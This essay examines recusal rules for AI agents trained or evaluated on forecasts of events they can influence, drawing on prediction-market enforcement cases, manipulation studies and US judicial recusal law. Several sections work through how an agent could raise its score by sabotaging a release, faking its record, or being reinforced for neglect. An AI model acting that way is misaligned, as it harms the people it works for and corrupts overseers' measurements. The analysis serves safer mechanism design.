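# Recusal rules for AI agents scored on outcomes they can influence

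## Scoring an agent on an outcome it can change

Recusal means that a party withdraws from a decision, or from payment on an event, because it stands to gain from the result and can also affect it. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, steps aside from that company's cases. The same conflict can arise for AI agents, which are AI systems that not only answer questions but also take actions, such as writing code or sending messages. Developers now train and test some of these systems on how well they forecast real events. An agent that can also affect such an event can improve its score without forecasting any better, by changing what happens or the record of what happened.

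A party's *stake* in an event is what it gains or loses depending on the outcome, whether in money, a score or reward in training. Its *influence* is its ability to change the probability of the event or the record of it. Recusal rules are for parties with both, since either one alone is harmless enough. For example, a meteorologist with a bonus for accuracy has a stake in tomorrow's rain but no influence over it, and a minister who has no bet on a tax rate can set it without having a stake.

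### Reward and evaluation

People can use a score to evaluate an agent or to train it. In evaluation, they use the score to measure the agent and compare it with others, which does not change the agent. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for instance, reports how accurately different agents forecast 229 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and real-world time series. In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, which the training procedure uses to adjust the model so that behaviour that preceded a high score becomes more likely.

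The simplest way to reward forecasting is to use events that are already over, which the agent cannot change. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a language model reads a question, gives a probability and receives a reward. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) adds web search, using more than 2,100 closed questions from the betting site Polymarket and filters that hide anything published after each question's cutoff.

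In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to forecast events that were still undecided. At eight each evening, their system collects questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The agent must search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the forecast along with the searches. At half past eight the following evening, software matched to each source website looks up the resolution, the official finding that determines the score. The system then computes the reward, attaches it to the stored record and updates the model. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer on time, and Han and colleagues discarded them.

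An agent that can only search the web cannot affect the temperature in Dallas, but one with write access to a company's code has considerable influence over what the company releases.

### What an accuracy score pays for

All four of these projects use the Brier loss, (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The training reward is the negative of this loss. A forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

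Now let *p* be the true probability of the event. The expected loss is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The last term is the expected loss added by misreporting. It is zero only when *f* = *p*, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work through a case with *p* = 0.6, where the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24 and an exaggerated forecast of 0.75 has an expected loss of 0.2625. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) stress in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the guarantee that honesty minimizes expected loss assumes the prediction cannot influence the outcome.

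The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain the event is. An agent with influence can choose its value, while a forecaster without influence has to take it as given. The term peaks at 0.25 when the event has a 50% chance of happening and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or certain not to happen.

An agent might forecast whether a software release will ship by Friday while also working on that release. Without the agent's influence, the release has a 0.6 chance of shipping on time. The agent could raise that chance to 0.95 by working hard on the release, or lower it to 0.02 by sabotaging it.

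| What the agent does | Chance of shipping | Expected loss if it forecasts that chance honestly | Expected loss if it has already filed a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the release alone | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Helps | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |
| Sabotages | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.356 |

Sabotage scores best when the forecast in every row is honest, but only because 0.02 is closer to zero than 0.95 is to one. The formula does not account for the company wanting its software. Breaking a build is also usually less work than finishing one.

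Whether sabotage improves the agent's score also depends on how far the agent can lower the event's chance. Lowering it slightly from 0.6 worsens the score, because the event becomes less predictable as its chance approaches 0.5. Sabotage improves the score only if the chance drops below 0.4, so a weak agent in this position does better by helping. If the release had started at 0.3, even slight sabotage would have improved the score.

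The last column of the table is about timing. Once an agent has filed a forecast, it gains by pushing the event towards the side it predicted, so a forecast of 0.6 gives it a mild reason to help the event happen. But an agent that plans ahead would choose its forecast knowing that it can influence the event later. It could file 0.02 on Monday and spend the week working to prevent the event.

Economists described this problem in human organisations well before anyone trained language models to forecast. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives almost the same example, an in-house prediction market on a product release that may reward sabotage. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models staff who bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and who can put in effort to help or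 hinder it. In the model, each trader pushes the project in the direction of their bet. The efforts of optimists and pessimists partly cancel out, which wastes work, but the net effect usually still shifts the project's chances. The model is theoretical, and the paper leaves the size of the effect in real markets to later work.

### Three routes, and one thing that is not a route

The release agent can affect its score through the forecast, through its other actions, or through the measurement.

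A forecast can influence the outcome only if someone sees it. If the agent announces a 0.2 chance on Monday, a manager may give up on the release and move the engineers elsewhere. Researchers call a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts a performative prediction, and it can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, while a high predicted risk of readmission can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system recommends the fastest road and so many drivers take it that it jams. None of these cases requires any intent to manipulate.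 Intent becomes a worry when the forecaster has a stake, because an adviser that optimises for accuracy has an incentive to steer people towards whatever action is easiest to predict, as Hudson argues in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

The most obvious way for an agent to influence the outcome it forecasts is through its other actions, such as fixing a failing test, leaving it alone, or introducing a fault. These actions affect the outcome even if nobody reads the forecast.

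In the measurement route, the agent alters the record of the release without changing the release itself. It might tag an unfinished build as shipped, or edit the date in the log. If the resolver then reads "shipped", a forecast of 1 earns a perfect score regardless of what customers received. This is measurement tampering, a kind of reward tampering, in which a system raises its measured reward by interfering with how the reward is computed or with the information used to compute it. Live training depends on the record because its resolvers read the source rather than observe the event directly.

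Each route needs separate attention because a measure against one can leave the others open. For example, sealing the forecast until Friday does not address the failing test.

Having inside knowledge about an outcome is different from influencing it. Suppose a progress report comes out every Wednesday. In half of all weeks the report is good, and the release then ships nine times in ten. In the other half it is bad, and the release ships three times in ten. An agent that reads the report cuts its average loss from 0.24 to 0.15. The software still ships in six weeks out of ten, so the agent has improved its forecast without changing the outcome, as a forecaster should.

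Ottaviani and Sørensen's central equation gives a trader's belief in log-odds (the logarithm of *p* divided by 1 − *p*, where *p* is a probability) as the sum of the trader's prior belief, the information in everyone's private signals, and everyone's manipulation. The last two terms move the belief in the same way, so a manager who sees only the market price cannot tell how much of it reflects information and how much reflects manipulation. The people with the most inside knowledge also tend to be the ones doing the work, so a rule that excludes engineers because they can influence the outcome also loses what they know.

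### Incentive and motive

The table above describes an incentive, meaning that some behaviour would raise the score. An incentive does not guarantee a motive, which is something in the model that makes it choose the behaviour for the sake of an end. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* when a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* when a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* when the learner actually does it.

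The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that an agent trained with reward is motivated by it. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded act. A robot rewarded for binning rubbish becomes better at spotting and grabbing rubbish. It comes to pursue reward only if thoughts about reward were already guiding its choices when the reward arrived. The essay also argues that selecting for high reward in training is not enough to create this motive, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

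This is a good argument against expecting every trained agent to scheme to raise its score, but a much weaker one against expecting sabotage, because training can reinforce behaviour that has no such motive. Suppose training runs the release agent four times on the same release. Three attempts forecast 0.6. The fourth happens to leave a failing test alone and forecasts 0.1, and the release slips. The fourth attempt loses 0.01 and the others lose 0.36 each. The update then reinforces everything the fourth attempt did, including neglecting the test, even if the agent never thought about its score. If no attempt ever involves neglect or sabotage, training has no such behaviour to reinforce.

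*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this into a general account. Different motives can earn the same high reward: a desire for reward itself, a long-term goal that the AI can pursue only if it is deployed, or a patchwork of narrower habits. Where the reward is flawed, some other motive scores better than the one the developers intended, so training selects against the intended one. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference between motives matters even when behaviour in training is identical, because they lead to different behaviour in deployment. It also notes that the model leaves out an AI's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motives.

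This difference affects whether recusal works. An agent that sabotages for the sake of its score should stop once nobody scores it. But if an agent has merely learned to neglect marginal tests, it will keep doing so in the next code base, and an exclusion that begins after training comes too late to prevent the habit.

Myopic training, which rewards each step without counting its later consequences, may not stop an agent from changing the outcome it is scored on. Krueger and colleagues tested it in a toy game where an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step, so a properly myopic learner should never cooperate. Ordinary myopic training almost always produced agents that didn't. When the researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the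 best, cooperation often took over in large populations. A simple learning algorithm with no outer loop also failed in three runs out of five, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The games are tiny, and the researchers built them so that influence would be easy to find. Still, a developer who keeps whichever version of an agent evaluates best is also running a slow outer loop, so evaluation is less separate from reward than it first looks.

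### What an exclusion can take away

An organisation that wants both the work and the forecast from its release agent has five broad options.

The organisation can stop scoring the agent's forecast but let it keep working on the release and say what it expects. The agent then gets no reward for being right about the thing it knows best. Alternatively, the organisation can keep the score and remove the agent's control by taking away its access to the code and the release log, but this means losing the agent's work on the release. The agent would still have some influence if the organisation read its forecast.

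Dropping the event means removing the question from the scored set for everyone, and much depends on who decides to remove it. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) improves that average by skipping every question whose probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*. An agent with an average of 0.16 would therefore benefit from skipping any question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, including the one about the release. If it could declare its own conflicts of interest, it would have a reason to declare one on those questions.

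A narrower approach blocks one causal route from the agent's action to its score and leaves the others in place. The sealed forecast is one example. Krueger and colleagues tried another: they rotated learners among copies of an environment so that the benefit of any influence went to the next learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level in their toy tests but did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

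Finally, the organisation can let the agent keep both its stake in the outcome and its influence over it, but remove the incentive to do harm. In the release example, a bonus for shipping would do this if it were above 0.03, on a scale where the worst Brier loss is 1. The agent would then score better by helping than by sabotaging the release. Because the bonus does not depend on the forecast, the agent would still do best by reporting any given chance of release honestly. However, the bonus gives the agent a new reason to fake the release log, and the organisation has to know roughly what the agent can do to set the amount. This approach can also become much more expensive with many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a mechanism that never rewards undesirable actions must pay out more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants.

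## Prediction markets that bar traders who can influence the event

On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay out depending on whether a stated event happens. A "Yes" contract on a software release might pay $1 if the release ships by Friday and nothing otherwise, and the matching "No" contract does the reverse. When "Yes" trades at 60 cents, people usually read the price as a 60% chance that the release will ship by Friday. US-registered exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Traders can now bet on elections, Oscars, natural disasters and the release dates of video games.

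A trader's stake in an outcome grows with every contract they hold. An engineer in the release agent's position could raise the chance of shipping on time from 0.6 to 0.95 or lower it to 0.02. Buying "Yes" at 60 cents and helping would earn an expected 35 cents per contract, while buying "No" at 40 cents and breaking the build would earn an expected 58 cents. The Brier loss limits what a forecaster can gain on one question, but an engineer who finds enough people to trade with can buy ten thousand contracts.

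### Kalshi's rule and its first cases

Kalshi is a large prediction market supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Its Rule 5.17(z), quoted by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*, bars each "decision maker" involved in an event, and people with "any influence, directly or indirectly" over its outcome, from trading on it. Under this wording, Kalshi does not have to show that the trader used the influence or even made money. Unlike a judge who recuses and gives up the decision, the engineer can keep working on the release but has to give up the bet.

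Read literally, "any influence" in Kalshi's rule would cover every voter in a primary, and probably a football fan whose whistling distracts a penalty taker. Enforcing the rule that broadly would exclude most of the exchange's customers, so its reach in practice depends on whom Kalshi chooses to pursue.

On 25 February 2026 Kalshi announced penalties against two traders, and the CFTC's enforcement division published an advisory about them the same day. No registered exchange had previously pursued a participant over alleged manipulation of an event contract, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. One trader, a candidate for governor of California, bet about $200 on his own candidacy and posted about it on social media (Mikuta, 2026, *CFTC Plants the Flag on Regulating Prediction Markets*). Kalshi suspended him for five years and made him pay $2,246.36 in all. The other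 trader was an editor for the YouTube brand MrBeast (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Warns Against Prediction Market Insider Trading*). Kalshi suspended the editor for two years and imposed a payment of $20,397.58.

The law firm Katten's *Know the Outcome?* describes both traders as allegedly knowing the outcome in advance, either because they could control it or because they had learned it. "Control" is a little strong for a candidate, who can guarantee a loss by withdrawing but cannot guarantee a win. The distinction still matters because a candidate who bets has a new reason to campaign differently, while an editor who bets on a finished but unreleased video moves the price closer to the truth without changing the video.

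One job can put a person in both of these groups. Suppose the bet is on whether a presenter will say a certain word in the next video. The video's editor knows whether the word is there and can also cut it. Kalshi's rule is easy to apply here because it depends only on whether the trader has influence. A rule about the misuse of information would have to treat an editor who cuts the word differently from one who only noticed it.

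### What federal law prohibits

Federal law mostly regulates the use of information. Its main provision against insider trading in these markets is CFTC Rule 180.1, which prohibits fraud and deception in connection with swaps, futures and other commodity contracts. The rule creates no general duty to disclose private information before trading, because derivatives markets exist partly so that people with such information can hedge. A farmer who sells wheat futures knows the state of his own crop, and an airline that buys fuel contracts knows how much it plans to fly. A trader violates the rule by obtaining information through deception and trading on it, or by using information in breach of a duty to somebody else.

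An editor with access to unreleased videos very likely owes the employer such a duty. If a candidate decides to drop out of the race and then bets on it, it is much less clear whose secret the candidate has misused.

The law on manipulation also fits the candidate's case awkwardly. The traditional offence of price manipulation requires the accused to have intentionally caused an artificial price, meaning one that legitimate supply and demand would not have produced. If a candidate bets against herself and withdraws, the price of "Yes" on her victory falls to zero, which is the right price because she is no longer running. A prosecutor could still argue that the scheme as a whole was deceptive.

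The Commodity Exchange Act comes closer to a rule about influence in its definition of "excluded commodities", which includes occurrences and contingencies that have economic consequences and are "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. On a strict reading, whether a politician will run for office stops fitting that description once the politician buys the contract. However, the phrase only helps define a kind of commodity and sets no penalty for the trader. The CFTC also treats event contracts as swaps. Its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) quotes a swap definition that requires payment to depend on an event with a potential economic consequence but includes no condition about who controls the event.

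Registered exchanges have a separate duty to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". This duty concerns the contract, so it applies before anyone trades and can protect against people the exchange has never heard of. Its weakness is that exchanges largely judge their own compliance. Since 2000 they have been able to list a new contract without prior review by the CFTC if they certify that it complies with the law.

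### Candidates, soldiers and lists of offices

Kalshi disciplined three more candidates on 22 April 2026. Mark Moran, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate in Virginia, had traded on who would win that nomination and on "Who will run for public office this year?" Moran could determine his own outcome in the second market by running. He acknowledged that the trades were improper but refused to settle, and Kalshi fined him $6,229.30 on top of any profits. Matt Klein in Minnesota and Ezekiel Enriquez in Texas had each bought less than $100 of contracts on their own races. They cooperated and paid $539.85 and $784, respectively. All three received five-year suspensions, as the Californian candidate had in February.

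These sums are small. Lowenstein Sandler read the cases as a sign that exchanges are taking up their role as the "first line of defense". Violations like these are easy to find because the candidates trade on public questions that name them.

A day later the CFTC filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts. It alleged that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an active-duty soldier who had helped plan the operation to remove Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela, used classified information to make more than $404,000 on Polymarket. Prosecutors unsealed a criminal indictment the same day. The complaint relies on Van Dyke's duty of confidentiality and on a provision known as the Eddie Murphy rule, which bars trading on non-public information from government service. The alleged offence does not depend on the influence a planner may have over whether or when an operation happens, so a clerk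 who had only typed the plans and traded on them could face the same charge.

Members of Congress had meanwhile introduced more than ten bills on prediction markets since January. One of them, the PREDICT Act, would bar listed people from trading contracts on specific political events. The list includes the President, members of Congress, and their families, as well as political appointees, judicial officers and senior military figures. An exchange can check such a list far more easily than it can measure influence. But the list is a rough substitute for measuring influence, because it includes judicial officers, most of whom have no influence over most political events, and omits candidates who hold no office.

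### Barring the event instead of the trader

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule that would screen events rather than traders. It covers contracts that involve certain activities, including war, terrorism, unlawful acts and "gaming", which the proposal defines to include sport. The existing regulation, on its face, prohibits all such contracts. Under the proposal, the CFTC would judge each contract individually, using listed factors for and against it. The factors against include a particular risk of manipulation, unclear resolution criteria and a particular risk that insiders will exploit what they know.

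The proposal looks favorably on bets on who wins a game, but treats several narrower sports contracts as likely to be against the public interest, including those on player injuries, referees' decisions, fights and single actions such as a baseball pitch. In most of these, one person can decide the outcome with little effort or sacrifice. A pitcher can throw one ball wide and still win the game, but to lose the game on purpose he would have to outweigh the efforts of everyone else on the field and give up a win he presumably wants.

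Removing such a contract eliminates every trader's stake, so the exchange does not need to know which accounts belong to the pitcher's relatives. The public also loses the forecast, which hardly matters for a single pitch but would matter a lot for an election.

The proposal would not help much with the cases Kalshi has brought. The proposal's definition of gaming excludes elections and awards, so contracts on them would normally stay outside this kind of review. So would an ordinary contract on a software release or tomorrow's temperature. For those events, the exchange still has to rely on excluding traders and on its duty to avoid contracts that people can easily manipulate. The CFTC took comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026.

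### The temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the station recorded sudden jumps of 4°C and 5°C. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the second evening, the temperature had fallen to 16.9°C from a late-afternoon peak of 18.8°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped abruptly. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual volume for Paris.

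One anonymous trader had bet that 18°C would not be the day's high. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports a $119 stake and a $21,398 profit. If each winning contract paid $1, the trader paid about half a cent for each, a price that implied about a 0.5% chance of winning. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager. The trader later deleted the account.

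Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police. The complaint relied partly on physical signs on one of the devices, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national cybercrime office. In July the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, still wrote only that somebody "may have" hacked the sensors (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). The popular theory that someone used a hairdryer or a lighter comes from online forums. The evidence for tampering is strong, but the authorities have not publicly established who did it, how, or whether the winning trader was involved.

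If a stranger did walk up to the sensor and heat it with a hairdryer, a list of connected persons would have missed them, since it would contain people such as meteorologists and airport technicians. Kalshi's broader wording would cover the stranger, because heating the sensor influences the outcome, but Kalshi's rule did not apply to this bet, which took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange. Even if it had applied, the exchange could not have known to exclude the stranger in advance. An exchange can look up a candidate's name because a candidate has influence before placing a bet, but a person can gain influence over a sensor after betting, by travelling to it.

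Identity checks would at least help afterwards, but the ANJ criticised Polymarket for having none on the service that French users could reach. The people who noticed the anomaly were outsiders, including Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches that station closely because his firm certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. A less valuable sensor might have had nobody watching it.

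Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bettors, dev.ua reported. From 19 April it settled Paris bets on readings from Le Bourget, another airport, but someone could tamper with the sensor there too. A daily high is also unusually easy to manipulate, because one false spike can set it for the whole day but would barely move a daily average. A rule requiring several nearby stations to agree would have caught this case, given what Bubblemaps found.

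Bettors may try to influence press reports as well as weather station readings. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If a market resolves on press reports, a reporter's story can affect how it resolves.

### Pushing the price of bitcoin

A trader can influence a market price without tampering with anything. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single price at the close, which a service called Chainlink computes from many exchanges. A trader who held "Up" could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to lift that price to the starting price or above. Chainlink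 would then report a genuine price that the trader had influenced.

The bitcoin market is much larger than the prediction market. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. But a trader does not have to outweigh all of that trading to change the outcome. The median five-minute change in the price of bitcoin was 0.066%, so a small push at the right moment can be enough.

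Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before Polymarket launched any of its short bitcoin contracts with trading after the five-minute contract began on 12 February 2026. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window was about 50% higher, relative to the rest of the window, than before. The increase was almost four times as large in the 6% of windows where Polymarket traders still gave each side a 40% to 60% chance, and where a small price move is most likely to change the outcome. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in those close windows and a tenth in the others, whereas real news about bitcoin would have moved the price for longer.

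The researchers then looked for the strongest pushes by dividing the net flow in the last ten seconds of each window by the typical flow earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. The next table shows how often the less likely side won when the push was in its favour.

| Chance of the favoured side ten seconds before the close | Less likely side wins in normal windows | Less likely side wins after a strong push towards it |
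|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% |

The bottom row resembles the Paris bet. When almost everyone considers a question settled, bets on the other outcome are very cheap, so anyone who can reverse the result can make many times their money.

The table alone does not prove manipulation, because a burst of honest buying would also make "Up" win more often, and the comparison with normal windows does not remove that effect. The stronger evidence is that the bursts became much larger when the contract launched and that prices reversed afterwards.

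Dai and colleagues also considered whether dealers might have been hedging. A dealer who has sold many "Up" contracts could buy bitcoin to offset the risk. But the value of a nearly decided contract hardly changes with the price of bitcoin, so the dealer would have little to hedge in the windows where pushes overturned a near-certain result. Dealers' positions also built up gradually over the five minutes, while the bitcoin trading came in the last few seconds.

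The figures on who profited should be read with more caution. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could compute every account's profit. They classed 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators. To qualify, an account had to have traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

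The 821 accounts were selected because they profited in certain windows, so their profits in those windows do not show that they manipulated the price. Some may have been lucky, as the paper acknowledges. The Binance data do not identify traders, so nobody has matched a winning account to the person who pushed the price. The total is an estimate of what manipulators took, and it is probably too high.

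### Changing the contract

Barring everyone who can influence the price of bitcoin would be hopeless, because anyone with enough money can move it for a few seconds, and a suspended trader can open another anonymous account. Dai and colleagues instead examined two changes to the contract.

One is to make the window longer. In their model, ordinary bitcoin orders arrive one by one before the manipulator gets a chance to push. A fraction π of them come from informed traders, who always trade in the right direction, and the rest are random. Each order therefore points the right way with probability (1 + π)/2. With an even number of orders, a push can change the result only if buys and sells exactly balance. For two orders, the chance of that is

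2 × (1 + π)/2 × (1 − π)/2 = (1 − π²)/2.

If a fifth of the orders are informed, this comes to 48%. The same calculation gives about 20% for ten orders and 4% for fifty. The manipulator can still push as hard as before, but the market has usually moved too far from the line for that to matter.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this prediction. It used the same settlement rule as the five-minute contract and traded heavily before that contract existed. When it settled, net flow on Binance rose by only about 7%, and the researchers found no reversal afterwards.

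The other change is to settle on an average price. Polymarket announced this on 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the first version of the study. From 14 August, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in only the final ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect. The surge in trading before the close largely disappeared. After strong pushes towards the less likely side, that side no longer won more often than in normal windows. The researchers found no signs that manipulators had started spreading their orders over the whole minute.

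They also report that 921 accounts, which they had classed as manipulators in the 79 days before the change, made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a group of lucky traders would also have stopped making money once their luck ran out. But the change in bitcoin trading supports the same conclusion and does not depend on which accounts the researchers picked.

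With averaging, the exchange does not have to identify anyone or prove intent, and people with real information about bitcoin can still trade the contract. It works here because keeping up a push on the price for a full minute is expensive. It would not work against Moran, because he can keep to his decision to run for office for as long as he likes.

### The case for letting insiders trade

Some scholars, including the law professors Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques, oppose strict bans on insiders. The classic argument, which Henry Manne made about the stock market in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), is that insiders' trades make prices more accurate. This argument is arguably stronger for prediction markets. A stock exchange would still help companies raise money if its prices were a little slow to reflect new information, but a prediction market offers the public little except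 its forecasts, so it seems odd to exclude the people who know the answer.

When insiders are allowed to trade, every dollar they win comes from somebody who knew less, and people who expect to lose eventually stop trading. Market makers already pull back in this way from manipulators. In the closest five-minute bitcoin windows, they offered about 64% less to trade near the close than in other windows. Employers also have an interest in keeping their secrets. These drawbacks have to be weighed against better forecasts, and reasonable people could decide that a market on hurricanes or epidemics should admit everybody who knows something.

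The argument changes when the insider controls the event. Suppose one engineer learns on Monday that a release will miss Friday's deadline and buys "No" at 40 cents. An engineer at another company buys "No" at the same price and then causes a delay. Both make 60 cents a contract and push the market towards the correct answer, so the two trades are equally good if only accuracy counts. But the second company's release would probably have been on time if the engineer hadn't delayed it.

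So the argument from informative prices cannot justify the second trade, because it leaves out the damage to the event. Informed traders cannot undo that damage either. In earlier work by Hanson and Oprea, which Dai and colleagues cite, a manipulator can make a market more accurate because the chance to trade against biased orders attracts informed traders. But that manipulator wants to move the price away from the truth, and informed traders can profit by correcting a false price. They cannot profit by betting that a release will ship after somebody has deleted it.

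One argument for letting some people bet on events they can influence is that the bet can encourage a desirable outcome. An engineer who may buy only "Yes" on whether a release will ship on time has an extra reason to meet the deadline, as with a bonus. A rule could allow only bets of this kind, but everyone would have to agree on which outcome is desirable, which is easy for a release and impossible for an election. The exchange would also have to stop the engineer from selling as soon as trouble appeared. Even then, the bet would give the engineer a reason to mark an unfinished build as shipped.

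### Automated traders and AI companies

The quoted part of Kalshi's rule does not distinguish between a person and a program, and in simple cases it does not need to. For example, if a company's AI agent works on a release and trades on it from the company's account, the company is the trader and can influence the release.

It is less clear what happens when the bet and the influence belong to different customers of the same AI model. A gambler might use one copy of the model to bet on a software release, while the software firm uses another copy to decide whether the release is ready. Neither customer has both a bet and influence, but if the two copies can predict each other's choices or exchange messages, the arrangement could work much like one trader who has both. An exchange that checks only who owns the account would not detect this.

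Staff at AI companies pose a more familiar problem, since people also bet on when new models will come out. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and that company policy forbids this. Such a policy clearly covers a researcher who hears the launch date in a meeting and bets on it, but it fits less well when a manager bets first and then chooses the date.

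## Recusal of judges and government officials

Unlike Kalshi's rule, which bars insiders from betting, recusal lets a judge keep a financial stake in the case. The judge's shares can still rise or fall with the verdict, but they do no harm because someone else decides it.

Recusal suits courts because they can usually give a case to another judge, whereas an exchange could hardly ask a software firm to reassign its engineers. United States law is a useful example because Congress wrote rather different rules for federal judges and officials, and outsiders have counted how often judges broke theirs.

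### The rule for judges

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires judges to step aside from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", whether or not they are actually biased. It also lists specific conflicts that require recusal, including having worked on the matter as a lawyer, having a close relative in the case, and having a financial interest in one of the parties.

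A financial interest includes any ownership, "however small", so a judge who owns a single share in one of the parties must step aside, whether or not the case could affect the share price. For most other interests, such as a loan to a party, the judge must step aside only if the outcome could substantially affect the interest.

*To recuse or not?*, an article in the ABA Journal, describes a case that depended on the difference between owning a company's stock and holding its debt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, many of the resulting lawsuits went to Judge Carl Barbier, who held a small amount of debentures, a form of corporate debt, in two of the companies involved. He sold them early in the case, but the companies still asked him to withdraw. An appeals court held that he could stay because debentures, unlike even one share of stock, were not the kind of interest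 that required recusal.

Benjamin Johnson, a law professor who has studied missed recusals, points out that a lender and a shareholder both gain when a company does well. Call options also fall outside the rule, even though they are bets on the company's performance. The line is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but it is much easier for a clerk to check whether a judge owns a share than to estimate how much a ruling might affect a debt.

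Judges do not have to recuse themselves over shares held through a mutual fund unless they help manage the fund. Without this exception, a judge with ordinary retirement savings might have to avoid most cases involving large companies.

The rule also covers families. Judges must treat the financial interests of a spouse, or of a minor child living at home, as their own. They must also withdraw if a relative from a wider circle, which includes aunts, uncles, nephews and nieces, is a party, a lawyer in the case or a likely witness, or has an interest that the judge knows the outcome could substantially affect. The financial rule applies only to interests the judge knows about. To prevent judges from avoiding recusal by staying ignorant, section 455 also directs them to keep track of their own finances and make a reasonable effort to learn about those of their spouse and minor children.

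Personal knowledge of disputed facts is also a ground for recusal, because courts want verdicts to rest on evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge. The rule applies even though inside knowledge might help a judge reach the right verdict more often, as it helps a forecaster make better forecasts.

The parties can waive a conflict that arises only under the broad standard if the judge first discloses the reason for it on the record. They cannot waive a conflict on the list, so lawyers do not have to choose between accepting a conflicted judge and offending one who may stay on the case.

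A judge who discovers a shareholding after putting substantial time into a case can sell the shares and continue, as long as the outcome could not have substantially affected the shares' value. The judge then gives up the stake but keeps control, as traders do under Kalshi's rule.

### The rule for officials

The main rule for executive branch officials is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal law that bars them from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they know they have a financial interest. Participation includes giving advice and making recommendations. By that definition, an agent whose forecast leads a manager to cancel a release has participated in the decision, even if the agent cannot change the code.

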